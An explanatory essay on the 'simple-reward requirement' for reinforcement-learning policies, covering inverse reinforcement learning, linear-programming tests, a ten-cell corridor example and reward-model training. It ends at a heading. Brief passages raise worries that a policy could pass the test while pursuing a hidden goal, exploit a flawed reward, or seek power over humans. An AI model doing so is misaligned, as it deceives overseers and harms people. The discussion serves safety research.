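# Requiring AI policies to be explainable by simple rewards

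## What does it mean to explain a policy by a reward, and why might that help safety?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives each step a number, and training adjusts the system to increase the total. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. Today that rule is usually a large neural network, and finding out what it will do in a new situation mostly requires testing it there.

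One idea for making such systems safer, the simple-reward requirement, is to accept a learned policy only if people can explain it as the pursuit of a simple reward. A developer writes down a small class of reward functions that people can read, such as all weighted sums of five named features, and rejects any policy that no reward in the class explains. The policy itself can still be complicated, whereas the rival idea of a structured policy requires a decision tree or program short enough to read directly.

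### A drive to the airport

Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport. The standard model of a task like this is the Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) define it in nearly the same way. The process has states (which junction the car has reached), actions (left, right, straight on), a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so anything that matters from earlier in the trip has to be included in the state.

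The process also has a reward function R, whose number for a step indicates, in the words of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the "desirability" of states and actions. Last comes a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. The return of a whole trip is the discounted sum

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ for the second, and so on.

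Suppose the reward is 100 on arrival and 0 everywhere else, each step takes a minute, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At a fork, one road reaches the airport in 30 minutes and the other in 40. The first is worth 100 × 0.99³⁰, or about 74, and the second about 67. The shorter road has the higher value even though the reward function contains nothing about time.

Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return still available after taking action a in state s. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state, so at the fork it always takes the short road. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can earn the highest possible expected return without being optimal in this sense, because it may choose badly in states it never reaches. For example, your friend can have a terrible plan for the far side of the river and still earn the highest expected return, as long as the car never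 ends up there.

Real drivers make mistakes, and most learned policies do too. A soft-optimal policy makes better actions exponentially more likely without always taking the best one. In the most common version, the probability of action a in state s is

exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′ and β sets how sharply the policy prefers the better ones. With β at 0.1, the driver at the fork takes the short road about 67% of the time. With β at 1, it is more than 99.9%. A second version, maximum causal entropy, has the policy maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step. Skalse and Abate defend it as a rough model of people who avoid plans that are easy to botch: a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because one missed connection ruins the advantage.

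Inverse reinforcement learning goes in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward. You watch your friend drive for a year and try to work out what reward the driving serves. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied this problem for Markov decision processes and found that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour, which they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They therefore added preferences among the rewards that fit. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, one of these was a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favoured a reward that is zero in all but a few states. So from the beginning, researchers used simplicity to choose between explanations. The simple-reward requirement goes further and makes having a simple explanation a condition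 for accepting the policy.

### The requirement, stated precisely

A policy π meets the requirement if a chosen planner, given some reward R in the reward class, produces a policy within a tolerance ε of π. R then rationalizes π, meaning that π is optimal or nearly optimal for R. Anyone applying the rule has to fix the reward class, the planner and the tolerance in advance, and each choice affects which policies meet the requirement.

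A natural model for the class of rewards comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It was used for tasks such as driving, where people know roughly what matters but find it hard to write down the trade-offs. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. For the airport run, these might be arrival, minutes on the road, fuel, speeding and near misses, so five weights would describe everything the driver is supposed to care about.

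The planner, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model, is the assumed link between reward and behaviour. It may be exact optimality or one of the soft versions, and it includes the discount factor and the transition probabilities, which are easy to overlook. If γ is 1 in the example, both roads are worth 100, so the reward no longer explains why your friend consistently prefers the short one. Skalse and Abate proved that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

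The test needs some tolerance because no trained network is perfectly optimal for any readable reward. With an exact planner, the obvious measure is the shortfall in expected return, which is the best return achievable under R minus the return π achieves. If the tolerance ε is 2, a driver who takes the long road one time in five passes (the shortfall is about 1.4) and one who takes it half the time fails (3.5). With a soft planner, the measure would be how probable the observed actions are. A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so the result can only be a matter of degree. A policy can also have a small average shortfall and still cause rare disasters. If only arrival earns reward, a policy that drives into the river on one trip in ten thousand loses less than 0.01.

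A developer can use the requirement as a test of a finished policy or as a constraint during training. To test a policy, which may have been trained by any method, the developer finds the reward in the class that fits it best, measures the misfit, and accepts or rejects the policy. To constrain training, the developer either searches only among policies that some reward in the class rationalizes, or penalizes policies for straying from that set. Only the constraint directly changes the policy, but in practice testing may also shape it, since a developer who tests, rejects, retrains and tests again is selecting for policies that pass.

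### Why a reward might be simpler than a policy

The case for explaining policies by rewards rests on the old observation that what an agent is trying to do is often much simpler than how it does it. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." Gleave and Toyer write that specifying a reward is often easier than specifying the steps of a policy, but that it can still be hard. Even putting a peg in a hole using camera images requires a non-trivial reward function.

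In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, illustrated a version of the argument about prediction by imagining a local friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident enough that they will arrive to get into the car. A longer telling, *Belief in Intelligence*, adds that he would predict the same arrival if the friend's house were somewhere else and every turn were different. It also says that the prediction depends on his knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The first of these conditions is the reward. The other two describe the planner, and he could not predict anything from the reward without them.

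A reader of that essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, yet nobody calls gravity intelligent. Another replied that if you block the hole, the ball stops somewhere else. If a road is closed, however, the friend finds another way to the airport. The goal explains how the behaviour changes with the circumstances.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used the airport example to argue for studying rewards as well as the policies trained on them. They expected the gap in complexity between the two to widen, because human objectives would stay about as complex as they are now or become more complex only slowly, while the policies of more capable systems could grow complex very quickly. But they also expected human objectives to be "too complicated to manually describe." They argued only that the reward is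 simpler than the policy, whereas the simple-reward requirement needs a reward that is simple enough to read. It is much easier to believe that such a reward exists for a task like driving to the airport than for running a company.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that learns from worked answers to questions. A maths problem, for example, may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or just in wording. The learner can assume that the demonstrator's policy, including how it words its answers, comes from a small class, or it can assume this only of the reward, which marks answers as right or wrong. The paper proves that the assumption about rewards is strictly weaker when the demonstrator always answers correctly.

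The proof turns any class of policies into a class of rewards with no more members. For each policy, it defines a reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to the rest. A small reward class doesn't guarantee a small policy class, because a single reward can have infinitely many optimal policies, one for every way of spreading probability over equally good answers. Even if you count only policies that choose evenly from some non-empty subset of the correct answers, ten questions with three correct answers each allow 7¹⁰ policies, about 282 million, for one reward. So if the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small reward class is no more restrictive than assuming a small policy class. This doesn't show that the reward for any real task is simple, and the rewards in the construction can be as intricate as the policies they came from.

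### Four meanings of "simple"

In that theorem, a small set of rewards is one with few members, which is only one sense of a "simple reward". People may also mean that each reward has a short description, that a learner can pick out a good enough reward from few examples, or that a person can read the reward and see what it favours. These properties often occur together, but a set of rewards can also have one and badly lack another.

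Joshi and colleagues give the example of a reward class made up of all the rewards that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can compute with different weights. With N weights of 32 bits each, the class has at most 2 to the power 32N members. That is small for their purposes, because the number of examples a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the class size. Yet nobody can read a reward like that, whereas anyone can read a weighted sum of five named features, even though there are infinitely many such sums.

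A reward with a short description can still be hard to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) took a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 on a corner square and 0 elsewhere, and applied "potential shaping", which adds reward for entering certain states and subtracts it for leaving them, without changing the ranking of policies. When the amounts were random, the result was particularly confusing to look at, although one line of code could generate such amounts. Their software could usually recover something close to the original reward, but rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed hard to read even after this processing.

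A reward can be easy to read and still hard to learn. The rule "never block an ambulance" is only four words long, but you might watch your friend drive hundreds of times before seeing whether their reward includes it.

Readability has no agreed measure. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lists sparseness, meaning few non-zero rewards, as one of three properties of an "explicable" reward. Jenner and Gleave agree that sparse rewards are often easy to read, but note that a reward with one value in one region and another everywhere else is also easy to read, though it isn't sparse. They suggest using several measures, each sufficient for readability but none necessary. The lack of an agreed measure matters because most of the theorems are about the size of a class or the ease of learning, while the safety benefits depend mostly on people being able to read the reward.

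### The hopes and the worries

The first hope is that policies explained by simple rewards will surprise us less often. If a driver's behaviour follows from five weights and competent planning, you can predict some of what the driver will do in situations nobody tested. For example, the driver will take a detour when a bridge is closed, and a passenger's offer of money won't persuade the driver to run red lights if money is not among the features.

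A simple reward may also give people an objective they can inspect and argue about. Michaud and colleagues describe a system that learns a reward from watching people drive. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the system learns to reward braking when the light is on. That mistake might go unnoticed in a large network, but if the reward were a list of five weighted features, a person with no training in machine learning could see the light on the list and ask why it was included.

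Inspection could also catch errors before anyone deploys the system. The alternative is to train a policy and watch it. Jenner and Gleave say this can be very expensive, and it leaves unclear whether a failure came from the reward or the training. Watching can also miss an error. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, on a small grid where an agent should get 1 for covering a goal block. The model instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which gives the same score when the agent covers the only block. They confirmed this with hand-edited images. Policies trained on the wrong reward did almost exactly as well as those trained on the right one, even on a grid with two goals. But if the grid had contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, the agent would have gone straight to it.

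The same experiment points to the worry about hidden goals. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and Gleave and Toyer note that some of them recommend different actions only in states the observer never saw. Suppose one friend drives you to the airport so that you can catch your flight, and another takes you because he has a parcel to collect there. Both take the same route, and "wants to reach the airport quickly" is a simple and accurate account of both. But if the airline cancels your flight and you ask to go home, the first friend will turn around, while the second might carry on to get his parcel. The worry is that a policy could likewise pass the test with a readable reward that is not the one it is pursuing, and that people would trust it more because it passed.

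The other worry is that the requirement might make the policy more goal-directed. Goal-directedness is the degree to which you can predict a policy's behaviour well by assuming that it pursues some goal. Many policies may not be very goal-directed, and may be closer to a bundle of habits that work in familiar situations. Requiring such a policy to look as if it pursues a reward could make it pursue one consistently, including in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans, meaning that power would help them reach their objectives, whatever those are. If that is right, and the simple reward leaves out something people care about, training for explainability might produce more of the power-seeking agents that safety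 researchers are trying to avoid.

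## If every policy is optimal for some reward, what does the requirement rule out?

Both worries apply only if the requirement rules out some policies. Unless we limit which rewards are allowed, it rules out none, because every policy is optimal for some reward that is easy to write down.

### Explanations that fit anything

The most trivial explanation is a constant reward. Like a reward of zero everywhere, it makes all actions optimal in an endless process, so a friend who flips a coin at each junction does as well as one who drives you to the airport. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this case pathological. They also describe a reward that copies the policy, much like the one in the proof by Joshi and colleagues. It gives a positive reward, such as 1, for what the policy would do and 0 for anything else. If the policy is deterministic,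 meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, this reward makes it the only optimal policy.

The copying reward can fail to make the copied policy optimal when a task can end. Suppose your friend reaches the airport in 30 steps, where the trip ends. A driver who copies the friend for 29 steps, drives back to the start and copies the route again collects more reward, even after discounting. To prove that any policy can be made optimal, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a reward of 0 for every action the policy might take and −1 for all others. This avoids the problem because no policy can total more than 0. The same reward works for policies that act at random, though they tie with every other policy that sticks to the same actions.

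Soft-optimal policies are no harder to explain. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and let the reward be

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s).

Cao and colleagues proved that π is then soft-optimal, meaning optimal when the agent gets a bonus for randomness. For the friend who took the short road 67% of the time, with β at 0.1, the reward would be about −4 for the short road and −11 for the long one. The difference of 7 matches the difference between the two roads' values in the original example (74 and 67), but this reward contains nothing about an airport. Many other rewards also fit the policy. With ten states and two actions, a reward consists of 20 numbers and a policy of only 10 independent ones, so by Cao and colleagues' count, ten numbers can be chosen freely.

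The same trick works for a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards that score a whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities that a model gives to its tokens. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the reward is ln 0.5 + ln 0.2, or about −2.3. With β at 1, a soft-optimal policy produces that answer with probability e^−2.3, or 0.1, the same as the model. Each policy has one such reward, which is as hard to interpret as the network it came from.

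Developers often fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then train a policy on it. Swamy and colleagues also proved that when the reward class is as rich as the policy class, as it is here, and the optimisation is exact, this gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly.

Rewards can also depend on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done. For any deterministic policy, including one with a memory, define a utility function U(h, a) that is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. In a process that never ends, the policy maximises this function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar argument in favour of training agents on learned rewards. It points out that if there are any histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, some reward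 has only such behaviour as its optimum. The same is true of disastrous histories. The argument shows that a suitable reward exists, but gives no reason to think that anyone could read it or find it.

So the simple-reward requirement rules out policies only by limiting which rewards are allowed. To see which policies a given limit excludes, we need to know which rewards make a given policy optimal.

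### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a known policy optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, go through the derivation, which is short. Take a deterministic policy π and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

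V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′).

The policy is optimal if you can't do better by changing the action in any one state. (If no single change helps, no combination of changes does either.) The reward R(s) is the same whatever the agent does in s, so only the next states matter, and the condition is

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

Now write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, P_a for the matrix when the agent always takes action a, and I for the identity matrix. The first equation gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and putting that into the second gives

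(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the only unknown here, and it enters linearly. Each pair of a state and an alternative action therefore gives one linear inequality, and a reward rationalizes the policy exactly when it satisfies all of them. Computers can solve such systems quickly. Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward in 1.65 seconds on a grid of 256 cells with five actions.

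### Restricting the reward to named features

If the reward has to be a weighted sum of named features, the unknowns shrink from one number per state to one per feature. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequalities in this form. Let μ(s, a) be the list of expected, discounted feature totals if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The weights w explain the policy if

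w · (μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action b.

Suppose the reward for the airport run depends on two features, arrival and near misses, and arrival is worth 100 points. Taking the long road reduces the value of arrival by about 7.1 points compared with the short one because you arrive later. On weekdays, the short road brings 0.4 more near misses on average, after discounting, and your friend takes the long road. The penalty for a near miss must then be at least 7.1/0.4, or about 18 points. At night, the short road brings only 0.1 more near misses and your friend takes it, so the penalty can be at most 7.1/0.1, or about 71 points. Any penalty between these limits explains both choices.

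But suppose that on Sundays, when the difference is only 0.05, your friend takes the long road again. That requires a penalty of at least 141, but the penalty must also be below 71. Changing the value of arrival doesn't help, because the limits move with it. Your friend may like the view on Sundays, but "view" is not among the features, so your friend's choices fail the requirement. A copying reward would have explained all three choices.

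The strength of the test depends on the behaviour it is applied to. Brown and Niekum use a small grid with white and grey cells, where the reward is one weight for each colour. The full policy avoids the grey cell even when that takes a detour, which shows that grey is worse than white. A single demonstration along a white path shows only that grey is no better, so the two weights could be equal. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner, where the agent has to go around the grey cell, narrows the weights down as much as the full policy does. Brown and Niekum were looking for good teaching examples, and a developer testing a policy would want the same kind.

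### Zero always passes

Finding weights that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. This one can't test a policy as it stands, because zero weights satisfy every inequality whatever the policy, so even the Sunday driver passes. The developer has to add a requirement, usually that the policy beat its alternatives by some margin.

Ng and Russell's own program picks the reward that maximises the total gap between the policy's action and the next-best one, minus their penalty on large rewards. But Zhu and colleagues show that if the penalty is too strong, the solution is again the reward that is zero everywhere. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead maximises the gap between the policy and a clearly worse one, such as a policy that acts at random.

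A margin means little until the developer fixes the scale of the reward, because multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the margin by ten. The tolerance ε has the same problem. A tolerance of 2 was sensible when arrival was worth 100, but if arrival were worth 1, a driver who never reached the airport would fall short by only 0.74 and would pass. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by using only non-negative rewards that add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows the constant reward, so the developer also needs a margin.

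The tolerance can also apply to the inequalities. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, uses slack variables, which measure how much the policy violates each inequality. A developer could accept the policy if the sum of these variables is small enough.

Another option is to require that the policy be the only optimal one. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this holds exactly when all the inequalities are strict. However, this requirement can rule out policies that obviously pursue a goal.

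### A corridor with ten cells

In one example, an agent can move left or right along a corridor of ten cells, with a wall at each end. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. The reward class has ten reward functions, one for each possible goal cell. Each function gives 1 for every step the agent spends on its goal cell and 0 for every other step.

A deterministic policy picks left or right in each of the 10 cells, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Suppose the goal is cell 4. An optimal policy has to go right in cells 1 to 3 and left in cells 5 to 10. In cell 4, the agent can't stand still, but it can return one step after moving either way, so left and right are equally good. There are therefore two optimal policies. One goes right in cells 1 to 3 and left in the rest, and the other goes right in cells 1 to 4 and left in the rest.

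The end cells are different because an agent can stay on either one by pushing against the wall. If cell 1 is the goal, only "left everywhere" is optimal, and if cell 10 is the goal, only "right everywhere" is.

The ten goals together produce only policies of the form "right up to cell k, left beyond it", with k from 0 to 10. That is 11 policies out of 1,024, or about 1%. In a corridor of 20 cells, it would be 21 out of 1,048,576. A small reward class can therefore rule out nearly all policies, and the share it rules out grows with the environment.

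Not all of the 1,013 rejected policies look like noise. "Go to the nearest wall" is simple to describe, but it fails because it needs a reward with two goal cells, 1 and 10. It would pass if the developer added such rewards to the class. Whether the requirement rejects harmless policies like this one depends on how well the developer guessed which kinds of goals to allow.

Even in this tiny class, seven of the 11 policies fit two different goals. An agent that goes right up to cell 4 and left beyond it eventually steps back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever, and either cell could be the goal. The exceptions all have goals near the walls. With k at 1, for example, the agent steps between cells 1 and 2, and the goal has to be cell 2, since an agent whose goal was cell 1 would stay there. So we often can't tell which goal an agent has, even though we know its whole policy and have only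 ten rewards to choose from.

The corridor also shows that requiring a unique optimum rules out too much. Every goal away from the walls has two optimal policies, so only "left everywhere" and "right everywhere" would pass. Requiring a margin over a random policy instead can keep all 11.

### What the reward may depend on

If the reward can be any ten numbers, one per cell, then 1,022 of the 1,024 policies are each the unique optimum of some reward. The other two are zigzags. One goes right in odd-numbered cells and left in even-numbered ones, and the other does the reverse.

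The first fails because only a constant reward makes it optimal. Going right from cell 3 is optimal only if cell 4 is worth at least as much as cell 2. Going right in every odd cell therefore means that value can't fall along the sequence 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Going left in every even cell means that it can't fall along 10, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 either. Together the two sequences form a loop through all the cells, so every cell must be worth the same, which requires a constant reward.

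If the reward may depend on the action as well as the cell, the copying reward explains the zigzags too, and all 1,024 policies pass. Requiring a state reward, which depends only on where the agent is, rules out very few policies, although it sounds like a substantial limit.

Rewards on histories can make behaviour optimal even when it depends on more than the current cell. For example, a guard who walks back and forth between the ends of the corridor sometimes goes left from cell 5 and sometimes right, depending on which end he visited last. Among state rewards, only a constant one makes this patrol optimal. A reward on cells and actions can do slightly better by subtracting 1 for bumping into a wall, but then pacing between cells 5 and 6 all night is just as good. A reward on histories can make only the patrol optimal, by rewarding the guard for reaching the end he didn't visit last.

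The requirement becomes weaker as the reward function takes richer inputs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats goals very broadly, as preferences between probability distributions over histories. That is reasonable for a general theory of goals, but a test that allowed all such goals would pass every policy.

A developer can also switch from one kind of reward to another without noticing, by changing what the state includes. If the developer adds "last end visited" to the state, the guard's reward becomes a state reward. For a language model, the state already includes the full text so far, with every token the model has written. A rule that allows only state rewards therefore excludes nothing, and the developer needs another limit, such as a short list of named features or a cap on the length of the reward's description.

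A developer can also strengthen the test by requiring one reward to explain the policy in several environments. Suppose an agent in the corridor always presses the left button, so it ends up in cell 1. If the developer swaps the buttons' wiring, it ends up in cell 10. A different goal explains each case, but only a constant state reward explains both.

Cao and colleagues proved that if you observe a soft-optimal agent's behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or sometimes just two discount factors, then either no reward fits both or the reward is determined up to a constant. With ten states and five actions, a reward has 50 numbers, while two policies have 80 independent probabilities between them, so most pairs of policies have no reward that fits both. A reward written to copy the agent's behaviour in one environment will therefore usually fail to fit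 its behaviour in the other.

The opposite approach is to let the reward change over time. Zhu and colleagues tried their method on the game of snake, where a new target appears each time the snake reaches the old one. They expected the ordinary program to return a zero reward, because the snake crosses the same cell in different directions at different times. So they cut the record into stretches and fitted a separate reward to each. This is sensible when you know that the target moved, but a tester who can cut the record anywhere can explain almost any behavior by fitting a separate reward to each step.

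### Sets of acceptable policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a reward can make every policy in a set of acceptable policies optimal, and no others, rather than fit just one policy. They considered Markov rewards, which depend on the present state and action (and possibly the next state) but not on earlier states or actions.

Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make only the acceptable policies optimal.

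Driving has the same problem. You might be happy with a driver who always keeps left or one who always keeps right, but not with one who switches between them. If the reward depends only on the stretch of road and the side the car is on, and both consistent drivers are optimal, then either side is optimal on every stretch, so switching is optimal too.

This doesn't contradict the claim that every policy is optimal for some reward. The copying reward still makes any deterministic policy the only optimal one. The paper does include one single-policy set that no reward captures. This happens because Abel and colleagues compare policies by their return from the starting state, so two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches always tie.

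Abel and colleagues found inexpressible sets in nearly every condition they tested. They drew 200 random sets of policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. The share of sets that fitted a reward fell as the policies in a set became more different from each other. It was higher when acceptable policies only had to be nearly optimal and better than all the others. For example, no reward makes exactly three of the four policies in the two-state example optimal, but giving one action slightly less reward puts the policy that always uses it last and keeps the other three nearly optimal.

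Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm, again a linear program, that finds a reward for a given set of acceptable policies or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy only with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which they proved is enough. The program is fast if rewards can take any value. If rewards can take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem that starts from a ranking of policies is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. This is a slight problem for the simple-reward requirement, because rewards with only a few values are often the easiest to read. It matters less if the class is small enough to check every reward, as in the corridor.

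The XOR example shows a limit on what one reward can do, but the requirement allows a class of rewards. If the class contains "1 for keeping left" and "1 for keeping right" as two separate rewards, and policies must be exactly optimal, only the two consistent drivers pass. In the extreme case, the class would contain a copying reward for each acceptable policy and would be just a list of approved policies.

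## How can training hold a policy to a small class of rewards?

A large neural network has too many possible policies to check one by one, as we did for the corridor. A developer who wants to keep a network within a small reward class has three main options: learn a reward from the class and train a policy on it, build a family of policies, each with a known reward, or train in the ordinary way and penalize the policy when no reward in the class fits it.

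### Learn a reward, then optimise it

Suppose a developer shows people pairs of trips to the airport and asks which they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer trip A to trip B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the total rewards of the two trips. A lead of two points gives a probability of 88%. The developer picks the five weights that make the recorded choices most probable, and then trains a policy on the resulting reward.

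If the second stage finds an optimal policy, that policy meets the simple-reward requirement, because its reward came from the class. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and the developer usually can't tell how far short, since nobody knows the best achievable return. So the developer still has to test the finished policy. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. And if the features leave out something people care about, even the best weights will give the wrong reward, and the policy may exploit the error.

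Developers already train language models on human preferences in these two stages, but their reward class contains every reward a large network can compute. The requirement would shrink that class and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

### A policy for every set of weights

Brown and Niekum's inequalities used the expected, discounted feature totals that follow from an action, also called successor features and written ψ(s, a). *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes how an agent can learn them without any reward. To give the agent a task, you supply the weights w, and it takes the action with the highest w · ψ(s, a).

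On a weekday, the short road to the airport has a discounted arrival total of 0.74, against 0.67 for the long road, but it has 0.4 more near misses. If arrival adds 100 points and a near miss subtracts 10, the short road scores about 3 points higher. If a near miss subtracts 30, the long road scores about 5 points higher. The developer can therefore change the policy's behaviour by changing one weight, without any more training.

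ψ depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the best thing to do afterwards depends on the weights. One way to handle this, called generalized policy improvement, is to store successor features for several policies and always take the action that looks best under any of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, but it may not be optimal.

Forward-backward representations go further and learn the features too. One network, B, turns each state into a list of d numbers. Another, F, takes a state, an action and an index z, which is also a list of d numbers. Training makes the product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) estimate how often the agent will visit s′ after taking action a in s, with later visits discounted. The policy for index z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), this policy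 serves the reward

R_z(s) = B(s)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z.

You can also start from a reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the index z for any bounded reward r as the average of B(s)r(s) over states. If the networks are exact, F(s, a, z)ᵀz is the optimal value Q* for r. The networks are usually approximate because they have only d numbers per state.

This route is attractive because choosing a policy from the family always means choosing its reward too. But with forward-backward representations, that reward is a weighted sum of features that a network learned, so people can't read it. Using named features would fix this, but the family could then perform only tasks that those features can express.

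The policies may also perform poorly on their rewards. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several problems, including the need for good exploration data and the difficulty of consistently getting near-optimal behaviour. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that biased value estimates can leave a policy simply imitating its training data. Some designs add imitation on purpose. For example, *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a family of policies for a humanoid robot and pulls them towards recordings of human movement, so the reward for an index explains only part of what the robot does.

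### Penalize misfit during ordinary training

A developer could instead keep the usual training objective and add a penalty:

λ × min over R in the class of (best return under R − the policy's return under R).

The penalty is the shortfall measured in the test of a finished policy, multiplied by a strength λ. The class must exclude constant rewards, or the penalty is always zero.

The penalty would be useful when no reward in the class fully describes the task, because the developer could train on something richer and still push the policy towards readable behaviour. But it guarantees less than the other routes, because training can produce a policy that fits the class less well but performs better. The penalty is also hard to compute, because finding the best return under each candidate reward is a separate reinforcement learning problem, and the best-fitting reward can change whenever the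 policy does. A linear program can handle this in a small environment. For language models, Swamy and colleagues write that it is unclear how anyone could enforce such a constraint except by learning a simple reward and then optimising it. A policy family might reduce the computation, since the developer could search for the closest index without training a new policy for each reward.

### When two stages equal one constrained stage

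Language models usually do better when trained through a reward model than when fitted directly to human comparisons, and Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why. Their proof about equally rich classes suggests that using a reward model should give no advantage. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements, so the extra step can only lose information.

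Their explanation is that the reward is often simpler than the policy, and that training finds simple rewards first. The second stage then searches only the policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards, a much smaller set than all policies. Developers may have been imposing a kind of simple-reward requirement without intending to.

Theorem 3.1 in their paper makes this precise. Let R_sim be any subset of the reward class. For each reward in it, take the available policy that comes closest to being soft-optimal, and call the set of these policies Π(R_sim). There are now two ways to train:

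1. Find the reward in R_sim that makes the human comparisons most probable, and train the soft-optimal policy for it.
2. Treat each policy in Π(R_sim) as a reward model that scores an answer by the sum of its log-probabilities, and pick the policy that makes the comparisons most probable. This is maximum likelihood over the restricted set.

The two methods give the same policy under two "realizability" conditions. The available policies must include one that is exactly soft-optimal for the reward found by the first method, and the log-probability reward of the policy found by the second method must belong to R_sim. The proof also assumes that each best fit is unique.

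The proof is by contradiction. If the methods disagreed, the second policy would fit the comparisons better than the first. By the first condition, the first policy fits exactly as well as the reward it came from, which is the best-fitting reward in R_sim. The second policy's log-probability reward would therefore fit better than any reward in R_sim. But by the second condition that reward is itself in R_sim, which is a contradiction.

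The methods agree even without the second condition if the available policies include an exactly soft-optimal one for every reward in R_sim. This helps with readable rewards, which rarely meet the condition because a sum of log-probabilities is rarely a weighted sum of five features. The condition isn't needed here because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the comparisons, and a soft-optimal policy's log-probabilities preserve those differences. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 2 and 1. The soft-optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, whose logarithms are about −0.31 and −1.31. Both numbers have dropped by the same amount, so the difference is still 1.

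The requirement of exact soft-optimality is harder to avoid, since no real training run achieves it. Still, the theorem holds for any subset of rewards, including the readable ones, so a developer who learns a readable reward and optimises it perfectly does no worse than one who somehow searches the restricted set of policies directly.

### Six explanations for the gap

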